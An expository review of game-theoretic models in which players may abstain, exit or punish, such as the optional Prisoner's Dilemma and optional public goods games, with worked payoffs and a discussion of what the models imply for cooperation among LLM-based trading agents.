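# Abstention and exit options and their effect on cooperation among AI agents

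## Cooperation games in which a player may decline

Game theorists usually study cooperation by giving each player two moves, cooperate or defect. Outside these models, most agents can also decline to deal, end a partnership that has gone badly, or sometimes hand the matter to a third party. Such options might make cooperation more stable, since a defector whom everyone avoids has nobody to exploit. They might also make it easier to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing, because an agent that can leave can escape the consequences of what it did. The question now matters in practice for AI agents, programs that run on large language models and act for people or firms, because these agents have begun to bargain with one another.

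In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic set up a small marketplace of this kind among its own staff. According to the company's *Project Deal* (2026), its Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them in a chat channel without anyone approving the deals. In the run whose trades employees actually carried out, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one negotiation, the seller's agent suggested about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bicycle in need of repair. The buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch, offered $55, and accepted a counteroffer of $65.

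The buyer's agent could have ignored the listing, or broken off negotiations at $65 and looked for another bicycle. If the seller had shipped the bicycle and the buyer had paid on trust, and the latch had turned out worse than the seller's agent disclosed, the buyer's agent might have wanted a neutral party to decide how much of the $65 to refund.

Software standards already provide some ways to decline or stop a task. For the Agent2Agent protocol, a common format for the tasks and messages that agents send each other, Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists "rejected" and "canceled" among the states in which a task can end, along with "completed" and "failed". One operation cancels a task in progress, and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* treats cancellation before completion as final. The protocol lists no operation for referring a disagreement to a third party, so developers who want one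 have to build it themselves.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a third move

The trade at a distance is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player model of a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if none do. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a version closer to commerce, in which Bill and Rose each own a cap that the other would prefer, and each decides whether to hand it over. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his cap, and the same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps even though both would rather have swapped.

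The game has four payoffs, ordered T > R > P > S. Each player gets R (the reward) when both cooperate and P (the punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its move alone.

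The Optional Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third move, abstaining. If either player abstains, both get a fixed payoff L, which is higher than the payoff for mutual defection (P) and lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R). The full matrix below lists the row player's payoff first, with the numbers for L = 2 in brackets.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) | L, L (2, 2) |
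| **Defect** | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) | L, L (2, 2) |
| **Abstain** | L, L (2, 2) | L, L (2, 2) | L, L (2, 2) |

Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because each defector gets 1 and could get 2 by abstaining. For this reason, Szabó and Hauert call abstention an "escape hatch" in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*.

The option to abstain leads to mutual abstention. This is a weak equilibrium, because a player facing an abstainer gets 2 whatever it does and so neither gains nor loses by switching. One player defecting while the other abstains is also a weak equilibrium, with the same payoffs. Every equilibrium of the one-off game gives both players exactly L, which is 2 here. If both players had some chance of playing, defecting would pay each of them strictly more than cooperating, so neither would ever cooperate. But abstaining is better than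 playing against an opponent who only ever defects, so in equilibrium at least one player must always abstain, and both get L. The option therefore raises both players' payoffs from the 1 they get from mutual defection to 2, but self-interest alone still does not get them to the 3 that mutual cooperation pays.

Whether a player does better by returning to the game depends on q, the share of cooperators among those who play. Abstainers don't affect the calculation, since meeting one gives a player L regardless. A defector's expected payoff is 5q + (1 − q), which exceeds L = 2 when q is above one quarter. A cooperator's is 3q, which exceeds 2 only when q is above two thirds. In general, the threshold is (L − P)/(T − P) for defectors and (L − S)/(R − S) for cooperators, and the defectors' threshold is always lower. So if between a quarter and two thirds of the players cooperate, and everybody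 knows it, defectors have reason to play and cooperators have reason to abstain. A right to refuse may therefore not protect cooperation by itself.

Changing L moves both thresholds. At L = 2.8, defectors join the game when 45% of players cooperate, but cooperators need about 93%. At L = 1.2, the thresholds are 5% and 40%. A higher L therefore keeps defectors out until cooperation is more common, but cooperators must also expect more cooperation before they join. Abstaining is useful only when L is between P and R. If L were below P, a player facing a defector would do better to defect than to abstain. If L were above R, players would have no reason to join unless they hoped to exploit someone.

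### Groups and populations

The public goods game is the usual model for cooperation problems with more than two agents. Each agent decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The rules multiply the contributions by a factor r and divide the result equally among all the agents, whether or not they contributed. Say four agents hold 10 units each and r is 2. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20. If one holds back, the other three put in 30, which doubles to 60 and gives each agent 15, so the contributors end with 15 and the free-rider with 25. A contributed unit returns only half a unit to the agent who gave it, so an agent always ends up with more by holding back, but if everyone holds back, they all stay at 10. The dilemma exists as long as r is larger than 1 and smaller than the number of agents.

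In the optional version, an agent may stay out for a fixed payoff, and only participants share the pot. Unlike in the two-player game, abstention changes the game for those who remain. With three participants instead of four, a contributor gets back two thirds of each unit contributed instead of half.

A payoff matrix covers a single encounter. To follow a large population over time, modellers often use replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. At each step, a strategy's share of the population is multiplied by its earnings and divided by the average earnings. If half the population cooperates, half defects, and they meet at random in the compulsory game above, cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors earn 3. Cooperators fall to a third of the population after one step and about 18% after two. Defectors earn more than abstainers only when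 cooperators make up over a quarter of the population. Defectors now earn about 1.7, so a newcomer that always abstains (a "loner" in the literature) earns more, at 2, and begins to spread. Once nearly everyone abstains, a few cooperators who meet each other earn 3 and can spread again, which is how cycles between strategies arise in these models.

Biologists interpret the changing shares of strategies as births and deaths. In social settings, it makes more sense to think of players switching to strategies that have done well, an interpretation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak. But players who choose deliberately would presumably copy only the best-scoring strategy, whereas under replicator dynamics every strategy that scores above average gains share. A result that holds under one rule may fail under another, and the people who configure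 AI agents may not follow either of these.

### Abstaining, leaving and calling in a third party

An agent that abstains declines a game before it is played. It may know its partner's reputation, but it has no experience of this particular deal and gains nothing from it. Leaving means ending a partnership or quitting a group after play has begun. An agent that leaves can act on what its partner has just done, so leaving is a more precise response to defectors than abstaining. But defectors can also use leaving, unlike abstention, to exploit one partner once and move on to the next, a strategy called hit-and-run defection.

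Some models combine features of abstaining and leaving. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) studies players who meet repeatedly and can opt out of individual rounds. A player who sits out a round after a defection is reacting to experience, as a player who leaves does, but the partnership survives and play can resume. This counts as abstaining here because the player declines each round before it is played.

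Instead of abstaining or leaving, agents can stay in the game and let a third party decide part of it. A mediator plays on behalf of the agents who choose to delegate to it, following a rule known in advance. An arbitrator settles a dispute after it arises, and its decision binds the parties. Unlike an agent that abstains or leaves, an agent that delegates does not necessarily give up what the partnership could still have produced.

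How much any of this helps depends heavily on the size of L. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014) point out in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs* that a player gives up L by entering the game. Writers differ on what L represents. The philosopher Philip Kitcher often has in mind an animal that goes it alone, such as a baboon that grooms itself instead of trading grooming with a partner. Others mean sitting out in order to find a better partner later. In that case a player may lose little by refusing. A buyer who turns down a dishonest car dealer can go straight to the dealer next door, while a buyer who has bought a bad car will wait years for another chance. For the agent looking for a bicycle, L would be mostly the value it expects from the next listing, so L would be higher when the other sellers were more honest. The basic matrix leaves this out because it holds L fixed.

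It matters just as much whether those who stay out still receive the benefit. An agent that declines the bicycle does not get it, and economists call such a benefit excludable. But suppose the agents in a marketplace jointly maintained a list of fraudulent sellers that anyone could read. An agent that declined to help could still read the list, so its abstention would be free-riding. In the matrix above, the benefit is excludable, because an agent that abstains gets L and nothing from the others' cooperation.

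### From the debate on exit to evolutionary models

Political scientists and economists took up these questions in the 1980s. *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, a paper from 1984, treats exit as a move that ends the group's effects on a person, good or bad. Assuming also that everyone maximises money, it predicts that cooperators will be more likely than defectors to leave a group when they can. The two thresholds in the worked example are consistent with this prediction. In the experiments, however, cooperators left no more often than defectors.

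A year later the economist Gordon Tullock argued that the option to exit discourages defection. In a broad market with many alternatives, he thought, traders should cooperate because otherwise "you may find you have no one to noncooperate with" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, 2015). He thought successful merchants had probably always known this. But the argument also requires that other traders find out who defected, because otherwise the defector can keep moving on to strangers.

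Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, proposed a mechanism that works without reputations. People tend to predict others' behaviour from their own, so someone who intends to cooperate expects more cooperation from strangers than someone who intends to defect. In the worked example, a would-be cooperator who thinks 80% of players cooperate expects 2.4 from playing and enters, while a would-be defector who thinks only 20% cooperate expects 1.8 and stays out. Cooperators then meet each other more often, and total welfare rises because mutual cooperation creates more wealth than any other outcome. Their laboratory data fitted this account. The mechanism works even if players cannot recognise a defector, but it requires the two types to hold different beliefs. If both knew the true value of q, the thresholds would favour defectors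 again.

John Batali and Kitcher then applied the idea to evolutionary models in a 1995 paper on the evolution of altruism. They compared populations playing a compulsory repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with populations playing two optional versions. The version they called semi-optional had the three moves in the matrix above. In the fully optional version, players also signalled whom they were willing to play, and only willing partners met. Populations in the compulsory game could stay at low levels of cooperation for many generations, while the optional games provided ways out of that state.

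The strategy that Batali and Kitcher favoured, Discriminating Altruist, cooperates with anyone who has never defected against it and refuses to play with anyone who has. Because it punishes by withdrawing, it never has to defect. In their analysis of five simple strategies, refusers replace defectors, Discriminating Altruists replace refusers, and defectors eventually return. Batali and Kitcher concluded that a population moving through this cycle would still be highly cooperative most of the time.

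Simulations with a wider set of strategies roughly agreed with the analysis, and cooperation was significantly higher in both optional games than in the compulsory one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives good reasons for caution, however. The simulated players remembered only an opponent's last two moves, so they could not use Discriminating Altruist, which requires remembering any past defection, and there is little analysis of which strategies sustained the cooperation. The fully optional game was slightly less cooperative than the semi-optional one, although the analysis had suggested the reverse. The rule of evolution was also unusual. Mixtures of the highest-scoring strategies replaced the lowest-scoring ones, which makes the results hard to compare with those from replicator dynamics.

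## Evolutionary models of one-off games with abstainers

Batali and Kitcher's players met the same opponents again and could refuse to play with those who had cheated them. In *Volunteering as Red Queen mechanism for co-operation in public goods games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) studied the option to abstain among anonymous players who remember nothing and cannot punish anyone or build a reputation. Cooperation still survives in their model, but its level fluctuates. The team's working paper *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (2001) contains the full derivation, which the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* later published as *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games*.

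The working paper borrows its motivating example from Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag together, but each hunter can also skip the work and still share the meal. Anyone who distrusts the party can catch a hare alone, and the hare corresponds to L.

### How the model works

A large population contains cooperators, defectors and loners. From time to time, N randomly chosen agents are invited to play a public goods game. Each agent chooses its strategy beforehand, so its choice cannot depend on who else takes part. Loners decline and receive a payoff of L. The remaining S agents play, and each cooperator among them contributes one unit. If only one agent accepts, the game does not take place and that agent also receives L.

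Payoffs here are net of the contribution. If r is 3, five cooperators contribute 1 unit each, share 15, and each gain 2. Five defectors each get 0. L has to lie between these values (in general, between 0 and r − 1).

Each cooperator gets back r/S of the unit it contributed. With r = 3 and S = 5 participants, that is 0.6, so contributing loses the agent 0.4. With four participants it loses 0.25, and with three it breaks even. With two, the agent gets back 1.5 and gains 0.5, whatever the other participant does. So once abstention has shrunk the group below r, contributing gives a net gain, and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

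Cooperators can earn more on average across groups, even though a defector always earns exactly one unit more than a cooperator in the same group. That gap exists because both receive equal shares and only the cooperator has contributed. Suppose all groups are pairs, r is 3, and half the participants cooperate. A cooperator earns 2 with another cooperator and 0.5 with a defector, or 1.25 on average. A defector earns 1.5 with a cooperator and 0 with another defector, or 0.75 on average. Cooperators do better on average because each gets back 1.5 units from its own one-unit contribution, whoever its partner is.

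Agents learn by imitation. Now and then, an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent picked at random. If the other agent earned more, the first agent copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. In a large population, this rule produces the replicator dynamics.

To write down the expected payoffs, let z be the share of loners in the population and q, as before, the share of cooperators among those willing to play. For an agent that is willing to play, the average of 1/S over all the groups it might land in is

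A = (1 − z^N) / (N(1 − z))

and the payoffs are

Defector: L·z^(N−1) + r·q·(1 − A)

Cooperator: the defector's payoff minus F, where F = 1 − r·A + (r − 1)·z^(N−1)

The probability that nobody else accepts is z^(N−1), and in that case the agent gets L. Otherwise a defector collects r/S from every cooperator among the other S − 1 participants, for an average of r·q·(1 − A). F, the expected net cost of contributing, is the unit contributed minus the expected return r·A, with a correction for the case in which the agent is alone and contributes nothing. F depends on z, r and N, but not on L or on how many of the participants cooperate.

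### Why the strategies cycle

Cooperators gain on defectors when F, the defectors' average payoff minus the cooperators', is negative. This happens when many agents abstain and groups are small. Loners lose ground when q, the share of cooperators among agents who join, is above L/(r − 1), where r is the multiplier on contributions and L is the loner's fixed payoff. Joining then earns more than L on average. With a maximum group size of N = 5, r = 3 and L = 1, F is negative when loners make up more than about 46% of the population, and the threshold for q is one half.

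When nearly everyone cooperates, groups are full, so defectors earn more than cooperators and spread. Once defectors make up over half of the participants, joining yields less than the loner's payoff L, and loners spread. When loners pass 46%, the groups that still form are small enough for cooperators to do better than defectors, so cooperators become a larger share of the participants. Once cooperators make up over half, joining yields more than L. Loners then become rarer, groups fill up, and defectors start to gain again. According to EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, an experiment with people later confirmed these oscillations.

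The cycle requires r to be above 2. When almost everyone abstains, nearly all the groups that form are pairs, and a contributor in a pair gets back r/2 of each unit. If r is 2 or less, contributors gain nothing from their own contributions even in pairs, so no amount of abstention gives cooperators an advantage over defectors. Every population then returns to universal abstention, with short bursts of cooperation on the way. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this case with N = 5, r = 1.8 and L = 0.5. They prove that if r is above 2, there is exactly one mix of the three strategies at which none of them gains or loses. At this interior equilibrium, F is zero and q equals L/(r − 1).

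### Abstention prevents collapse but does not raise earnings above L

Solving F = 0 for N = 5 and r = 3 gives z ≈ 0.461, so about 46% of the population abstains. With L = 1, half of the participants cooperate, so cooperators and defectors each make up about 27% of the population. The table gives the group size that an agent willing to play can expect at this point.

| Participants (S) | Probability | Gain from contributing one unit |
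|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | no game |
| 2 | 21% | +0.50 |
| 3 | 37% | 0 |
| 4 | 29% | −0.25 |
| 5 | 8% | −0.40 |

The gains in pairs exactly offset the losses in groups of four and five, so cooperators and defectors earn the same. A defector gets an average of about 0.045 from when nobody else accepts and 0.955 from the pots it shares, for a total of 1. All three strategies therefore earn the loner's payoff of 1. Everyone would earn 2 under full cooperation, while in the compulsory game everyone ends up defecting and earns 0.

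So the option to abstain leaves the population much better off than compulsory play, but no better off than if the public goods game had never existed and everyone had taken L. The two-player game of the previous section had the same limit, since each of its equilibria paid exactly L. Away from the interior equilibrium, the average payoff rises and falls, but each strategy averages L over a complete cycle. This is why the 2002 paper's title mentions the Red Queen, the Lewis Carroll character who says it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place.

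Making cooperation more productive raises neither the share of cooperators nor the average payoff. If r rises from 3 to 4, the equilibrium share of loners drops from 46% to about 20%, but cooperators stay at about 27% of the population while defectors double to 53%. The average payoff is still 1, although full cooperation would now yield 3. With the higher return, fewer agents abstain, so groups get larger, and larger groups favour defectors.

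Raising L to 1.5, with r back at 3, leaves the share of loners at equilibrium at 46%, because F does not depend on L. Cooperators rise to about 40% of the population and defectors fall to 13%. The average payoff rises to 1.5, the new value of L. Hauert and colleagues conclude that the way to promote cooperation is to raise L or to invite fewer agents. With N = 10 instead of 5, about 76% of the population would abstain at equilibrium.

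The population circles around these shares indefinitely, at a distance that depends on the starting mix. On the wider circles, it spends most of its time close to universal abstention, so 46% is a fair description only of populations that started near the equilibrium.

### Other ways of learning

Hauert and colleagues call their model "highly degenerate", meaning that its endless, neutrally stable cycles depend on special mathematical properties that most similar models lack. Small changes in the learning rule therefore change the outcome. If agents switch to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff, instead of copying another agent who earned more, the oscillations die down and the three strategies settle into a stable mix.

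Restricting whom agents can copy can have the same effect. Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, divided the population into two groups whose members play together but imitate only members of their own group. In one run, 70% of the population belonged to one group, seven players were invited to each game, r was 4 and L was 1. The larger group started with 66% loners and the smaller one with 55% cooperators, and the share of each strategy in both groups converged to a fixed value through shrinking oscillations. In another run, the smaller group started with 80% defectors, and the population ended up swinging between near-uniform cooperation, defection and abstention.

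Across the runs, the strategies' shares settled unless one group started out dominated by a single strategy. A higher L or a lower r widened the range of starting points from which the shares settled. But the long-run shares of the three strategies in the whole population were the same as in Hauert's equilibrium. Copying within groups can therefore make cooperation steadier without increasing it.

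### Two players, and players with fixed neighbours

In the two-player game the cycle breaks down. A pair is a social dilemma only if r is below 2, but the interior equilibrium exists only if r is above 2. A pair cannot shrink to a smaller group in which contributing would be the better choice. Szabó and Hauert found that when any agent can meet any other, all agents in the two-player game end up abstaining, whatever the starting mix and the parameters.

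They then placed the agents on a square grid, where each agent plays with and imitates only its four nearest neighbours. They set R at 1, P and S at 0 and L at 0.3, and varied the temptation T between 1 and 2. On this grid, all three strategies survive whenever T is above about 1.03. Cooperators form clusters, so they mostly meet each other. Defectors invade the clusters, loners replace defectors, and cooperators expand into the areas that loners hold. Individual sites keep switching strategies, but at different times, so the overall shares stay constant. When T is below about 1.03, clusters of cooperators can resist defectors without loners, and loners die out.

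Here the average payoff is higher than L, so the population gains from having the game available, although it earns far less than it would under full cooperation. The outcome depends on who is connected to whom, not just on how many neighbours each agent has. When Szabó and Hauert gave each agent four randomly chosen partners instead of four adjacent ones, clusters formed less easily and average earnings were lower. Above T ≈ 1.49, the strategies' shares began to oscillate. At T = 1.8, in a population of a million, the oscillations eventually left only one strategy, which was loners in 87% of runs and defectors in 13%.

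All three strategies also persist when the public goods game is played on a grid, and their overall shares stay constant, according to the review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014). With L = 1, Hauert and colleagues found that cooperators survived in the compulsory version only if r was at least about 3.9, but in the optional version at any r above 2. Loners disappeared above r ≈ 4.2, where cooperators could survive without them. At low values of r, however, the average payoff fell below L, so the population would have been better off if no one had played. Fixed neighbours can therefore push the average payoff above or below L, so the exact equality with L in the basic model is a special case.

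### Small populations and several kinds of loner

In a small population, a strategy can take over or die out by chance, even when its payoff is average. Jeong and colleagues studied such populations using a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. They let new strategies occasionally appear at random and asked when cooperators would outnumber defectors in the long run.

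They also allowed for n types of loner, all with the same payoff. Since the types behave identically, the only effect is that a random change of strategy is n times as likely to produce an abstainer. If payoffs have only a slight influence on which strategies spread and everyone can meet everyone, cooperators outnumber defectors when

(1 + n/2)·R + S > T + (1 + n/2)·P

where S is again the sucker's payoff. For the simplified game, this works out as c < b·n/(n + 4). Without loners, the condition is never met. With one type, c has to be below a fifth of b, with two types below a third, and with four types below half. As n grows, the condition approaches c < b, which holds whenever mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, 5, 3, 1 and 0, it takes at least four types.

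This condition does not depend on L. When payoffs matter so little, loners make up roughly n/(n + 2) of the population whatever they earn, and deviations from this share are too small to affect the balance between cooperators and defectors. When payoffs matter a great deal, L does affect this balance. Cooperators outnumber defectors if L is greater than c when there is one type of loner, and if L is greater than P when there are two or more.

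Outnumbering defectors is a weak standard for cooperation, though. With one type of loner and weak selection, each of the three strategies holds about a third of the population, and cooperators may be only slightly ahead of defectors. In simulations with 50 agents, a high L could leave cooperators ahead of defectors even though almost everyone abstained.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether abstention and fixed neighbours reinforce each other, using agents arranged in a ring. Under the more favourable of two replacement rules, where an agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place, the ring alone supports cooperation up to c = b/2. Abstention alone supports it up to b/5, and the two together support it up to 7b/11 (about 0.64b), slightly less than the sum of the separate effects. When payoffs had a strong influence, some combinations of c and L favoured cooperators in a well-mixed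 population but not on the ring. Fixed neighbours help cooperators interact mostly with each other, and loners break up groups of defectors.

### When abstainers take over

For cooperation to return, cooperators have to displace the abstainers who displaced the defectors. Simulations by Cardinot and colleagues show that this step can easily fail. In *The Impact of Coevolution and Abstention on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Cardinot, O'Riordan and Griffith (2017) put 10,404 agents on a 102 × 102 grid, each playing with eight neighbours. They used the same payoff scale as Szabó and Hauert but set L at 0.6. Whenever T was above 1.2, abstainers took over, and any remaining defectors were isolated among them.

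Szabó and Hauert had found lasting coexistence in a similar set-up. A follow-up paper, *Mobility restores the mechanism which supports cooperation in the voluntary prisoner's dilemma game* (Cardinot, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2019), traces a difference of this kind to the imitation rule. Under Szabó and Hauert's rule, an agent usually copies a neighbour that earns more, but sometimes copies one that earns the same or less. With this rule, all three strategies survived on a full grid of 160,000 agents with T = 1.4 and L = 0.5. Cardinot and colleagues then changed only the rule, so that agents copied a neighbour only if it earned more. Cooperators soon died out, and the population froze with a few defectors scattered among abstainers.

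When either player abstains, both receive L. A cooperator surrounded by abstainers earns the same as they do, so they have no reason to copy it. Under the noisy rule, a neighbour with equal earnings still copies it about half the time, which can put two cooperators side by side. These two earn more than the abstainers around them and can spread. The return from abstention to cooperation therefore depended on agents copying a strategy that earned no more than their own.

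Cooperation also came back under the strict rule when Cardinot and colleagues left some sites on the grid empty and let poorly performing agents move. The cycle reappeared for a wide range of payoffs when more than about 59% of sites were occupied. Below that density, cooperators could take over completely, but on a nearly empty grid they could not form clusters, and abstainers won.

In the 2017 paper, Cardinot and colleagues instead gave each link between neighbours a weight that multiplied its payoffs, and raised or lowered the weight depending on whether the link earned the agent more than its average. An agent could thus reduce a poor partner's effect on its payoff while keeping the link. With T = 1.9 and L = 0.6, abstainers took over when weights were fixed, all three strategies coexisted when weights changed in small steps, and cooperators took over when weights changed in large steps.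 Without abstention, defectors won at this level of temptation even when weights could change.

A better outside option (a higher L) had mixed effects on cooperation in this model. An L above 0.7 eliminated defectors in every simulated case. Above 0.55, a single abstainer could be enough to protect cooperators if it started in the middle of a large cluster of defectors. But a higher L also made it harder for cooperators to displace abstainers afterwards, and for some settings the two coexisted for a very long time. At very high temptation, an L between about 0.45 and 0.55 usually led to a quick takeover by abstainers.

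The loners in the models above refuse every game. Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention*, found that abstaining only some of the time supports cooperation better. Each agent in their simulation was a cooperator or a defector and had a fixed probability of sitting out each interaction. Agents copied both traits from successful neighbours. The grid again had 102 × 102 sites, but with four neighbours each, L was 0.4, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

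The three starting populations differed in how often agents abstained. In the first, no agent abstained. In the second, each agent either always or never abstained, with equal probability. In the third, agents' probabilities of abstaining were spread evenly from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. The third population sustained the most cooperation, whether agents updated all at once or one at a time. Its advantage over the second did not come from more initial abstention, because the average probability of abstaining started at one half in both.

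Cardinot and colleagues explain that cooperators need time early on to form clusters, and that those who sit out some of their games lose less to defectors while they do. In most cases with T below 1.9 and L below 0.8, agents that always abstained disappeared. Occasional abstention did not eliminate defectors, however. Cooperators became dominant only when T was fairly low and all agents updated at the same time. Otherwise, they coexisted with defectors. The evenly spread population also started with more variety than the others, which may account for part of its advantage, though the paper leaves the exact role of this variety open.

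### What carries over to AI agents

These models fit AI agents best when each agent's strategy is fixed until someone replaces it based on its results. For example, a firm whose bargaining agent loses money may copy the settings of a competitor's profitable agent, as in the imitation step of Hauert's model. In the models, the option to decline can be enough to prevent universal defection in such a population, even without memory, reputation or punishment. Applying them to a real marketplace would require measuring how many agents typically accept a joint task, how much of a contribution returns to the agent that made it, and what an agent earns by staying out.

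These models are a poor guide to how much AI agents will cooperate, because the same game produced endless cycles, a stable mix or a takeover by abstainers, depending on the replacement rule. Someone whose agent is surrounded by abstainers would see it earning as much as everyone else's and have no reason to change it. In Cardinot's simulations, this was enough to prevent cooperation from returning. Routine updates might act like the noisy rule, since they change agents for reasons unrelated to their earnings. If a careless change to an agent's instructions is more likely to make it refuse tasks than cheat, the population resembles the one with many types of loner, which favoured cooperators over defectors.

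Some agents may not take part in the imitation process. In *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024), people copy whichever strategy earns the most, while the bots keep the cooperative strategy their designers gave them. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023), people may copy a successful AI agent more or less readily than a successful person. Both models resemble a market in which people and software deal with each other more closely than a model with a single imitation rule for everyone does.

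Agents in Hauert's model change strategy one at a time, but if thousands of AI agents run on the same language model, a new version can change them all at once. Agents that share a language model may also make the same choice. Five copies with the same instructions might all contribute, and earn 2 each with r = 3, or all defect and earn nothing. A developer comparing a version that contributes with one that defects would then prefer the one that contributes, even though the groups are full and nobody abstains. This advantage would shrink as agents from other developers joined the groups, since a defector among four cooperators earns 2.4.

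Finally, an agent in Hauert's model commits to a strategy before it knows how many others will play, whereas a language-model agent may be able to see the list of participants first. With r = 3, it could then contribute in pairs and withhold its contribution in groups of four or five. Two such agents in a pair would earn 2 each, as much as under full cooperation and twice what anyone averages in the model, and they would have good reason to keep the group from growing to four.

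## Punishment in games that players may decline

In Hauert's model, abstention alone repeatedly restored cooperation, but defectors always returned. Punishment might stop them. In the models below, a punisher contributes to the public good and then pays to fine each defector in its group.

### Why punishers cannot get started

In a group of five, suppose contributions are multiplied by r = 3 and shared equally, and each fine takes 1 from a defector and 0.3 from the punisher. A lone punisher among four defectors contributes 1, gets 0.6 back and spends 1.2 on fines, ending at −1.6. Each defector receives 0.6 and pays a fine of 1, ending at −0.4. Defectors in groups without a punisher get 0. An agent that copies whoever earns more will therefore copy the defectors.

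Once punishers are common, they earn more than defectors. If four punishers meet one defector, every participant receives 2.4. The defector then pays four fines and ends at −1.6, while each punisher fines once and ends at 1.1. So punishment can keep defectors out once most of the population punishes, but a few punishers cannot invade a population of defectors.

Established punishers are also vulnerable to cooperators who don't punish. If one of the four contributors leaves the fining to the other three, it ends with 1.4 and they each end with 1.1, so it is free-riding on their punishment. If such cooperators replace the punishers, nobody is left to fine defectors.

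### Getting in through abstention

Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, argued that the option to abstain lets punishers enter a population. Loners displace defectors, as they do in the cycle without punishment. Punishing normally lowers a punisher's payoff, but among loners there is nobody to fine, so punishers gain as much from contributing as cooperators do. Punishers are therefore already present when defectors reappear.

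In Fowler's model, a very large population shares a single public good. He proved that if full cooperation pays more than L and the fine is larger than the cost of contributing, a population made up entirely of punishers is the only one that no small group of newcomers can invade. In one of his examples, contributing costs 1 and produces 3, a defector surrounded by punishers loses 2, and punishing costs 1. Punishers can then repel defectors who make up less than a third of the population. If punishers detect only some defectors, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the cost of contributing, so in this example they would need to catch more than half.

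Fowler dealt with cooperators who leave punishment to others by having punishers fine them too, even if only lightly. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues objected in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007) that his punishers fined these cooperators even when there were no defectors, and so no way to see who was failing to punish. They also objected that a lone contributor in his model could produce the public good by itself. After they corrected both assumptions, the model of a very large population gave no clear answer, so they modelled a population of 100 agents instead.

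The agents imitate those who earn more and very occasionally try a random strategy. Punishers fine only defectors. Groups have up to five members, r is 3, L is 1, and the fines are the same as in the example above. Because new strategies are rare, nearly everyone uses the same strategy at any given time, and the table shows the share of time each one prevails.

| | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
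|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory game with punishment | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Optional game without punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Optional game with punishment | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Optional game, punishers also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

A population of punishers lasts much longer than a population of cooperators. A single newcomer of either type takes over a population of loners with a probability of 7%. A defector that enters a population of cooperators takes over with a probability of 8%, but it has almost no chance against punishers. Only cooperators replace punishers, because they earn exactly as much when there are no defectors and take over by chance 1% of the time.

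The same chance replacement happens in the compulsory game. Cooperators drift in among the punishers, and defectors replace the cooperators. The defectors then remain, because there are no loners to displace them. Defectors take over even when the population starts out with punishers. Loners prevail only 9% of the time in the optional game, but without them punishers would not return after a collapse.

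Punishment also raises earnings. Each agent earns 2 when everyone contributes, 1 when everyone abstains and 0 when everyone defects. The shares in the table therefore imply average earnings of about 1.8 in the optional game with punishment, 1.3 in the optional game without it, and 0 in the compulsory game.

Fining agents who decline to play (last row of the table) makes punishment more stable once punishers are established, but makes it harder for them to become established. A lone punisher among loners now has four agents to fine, and its chance of taking over drops from 7% to 0.5%. Hauert and colleagues conclude that more compulsion can lead to less cooperation. Fining cooperators who fail to punish made little difference in their model, because punishers, cooperators and defectors were rarely present at the same time.

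### Payoffs that block the way in

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew called this the "first cogent mechanism" for starting the evolution of punishment, according to Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment*. Two years later, in *When does optional participation allow the evolution of cooperation?*, Mathew and Boyd (2009) varied how the benefit depends on the number of contributors, who consumes it, and whether free-riding yields more or less than opting out. They found that the option to abstain favours cooperation only for some of these payoffs.

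Whether a population can move from abstention to punishment depends on small groups being productive. In the model of Hauert and colleagues, two contributors among loners gain 2 each, the same as five contributors would. If the task were instead a whale hunt that yields nothing with fewer than four hunters, the first two contributors would each lose 1 while the loners around them earned L. Neither cooperators nor punishers could then spread when rare, and the population would keep abstaining.

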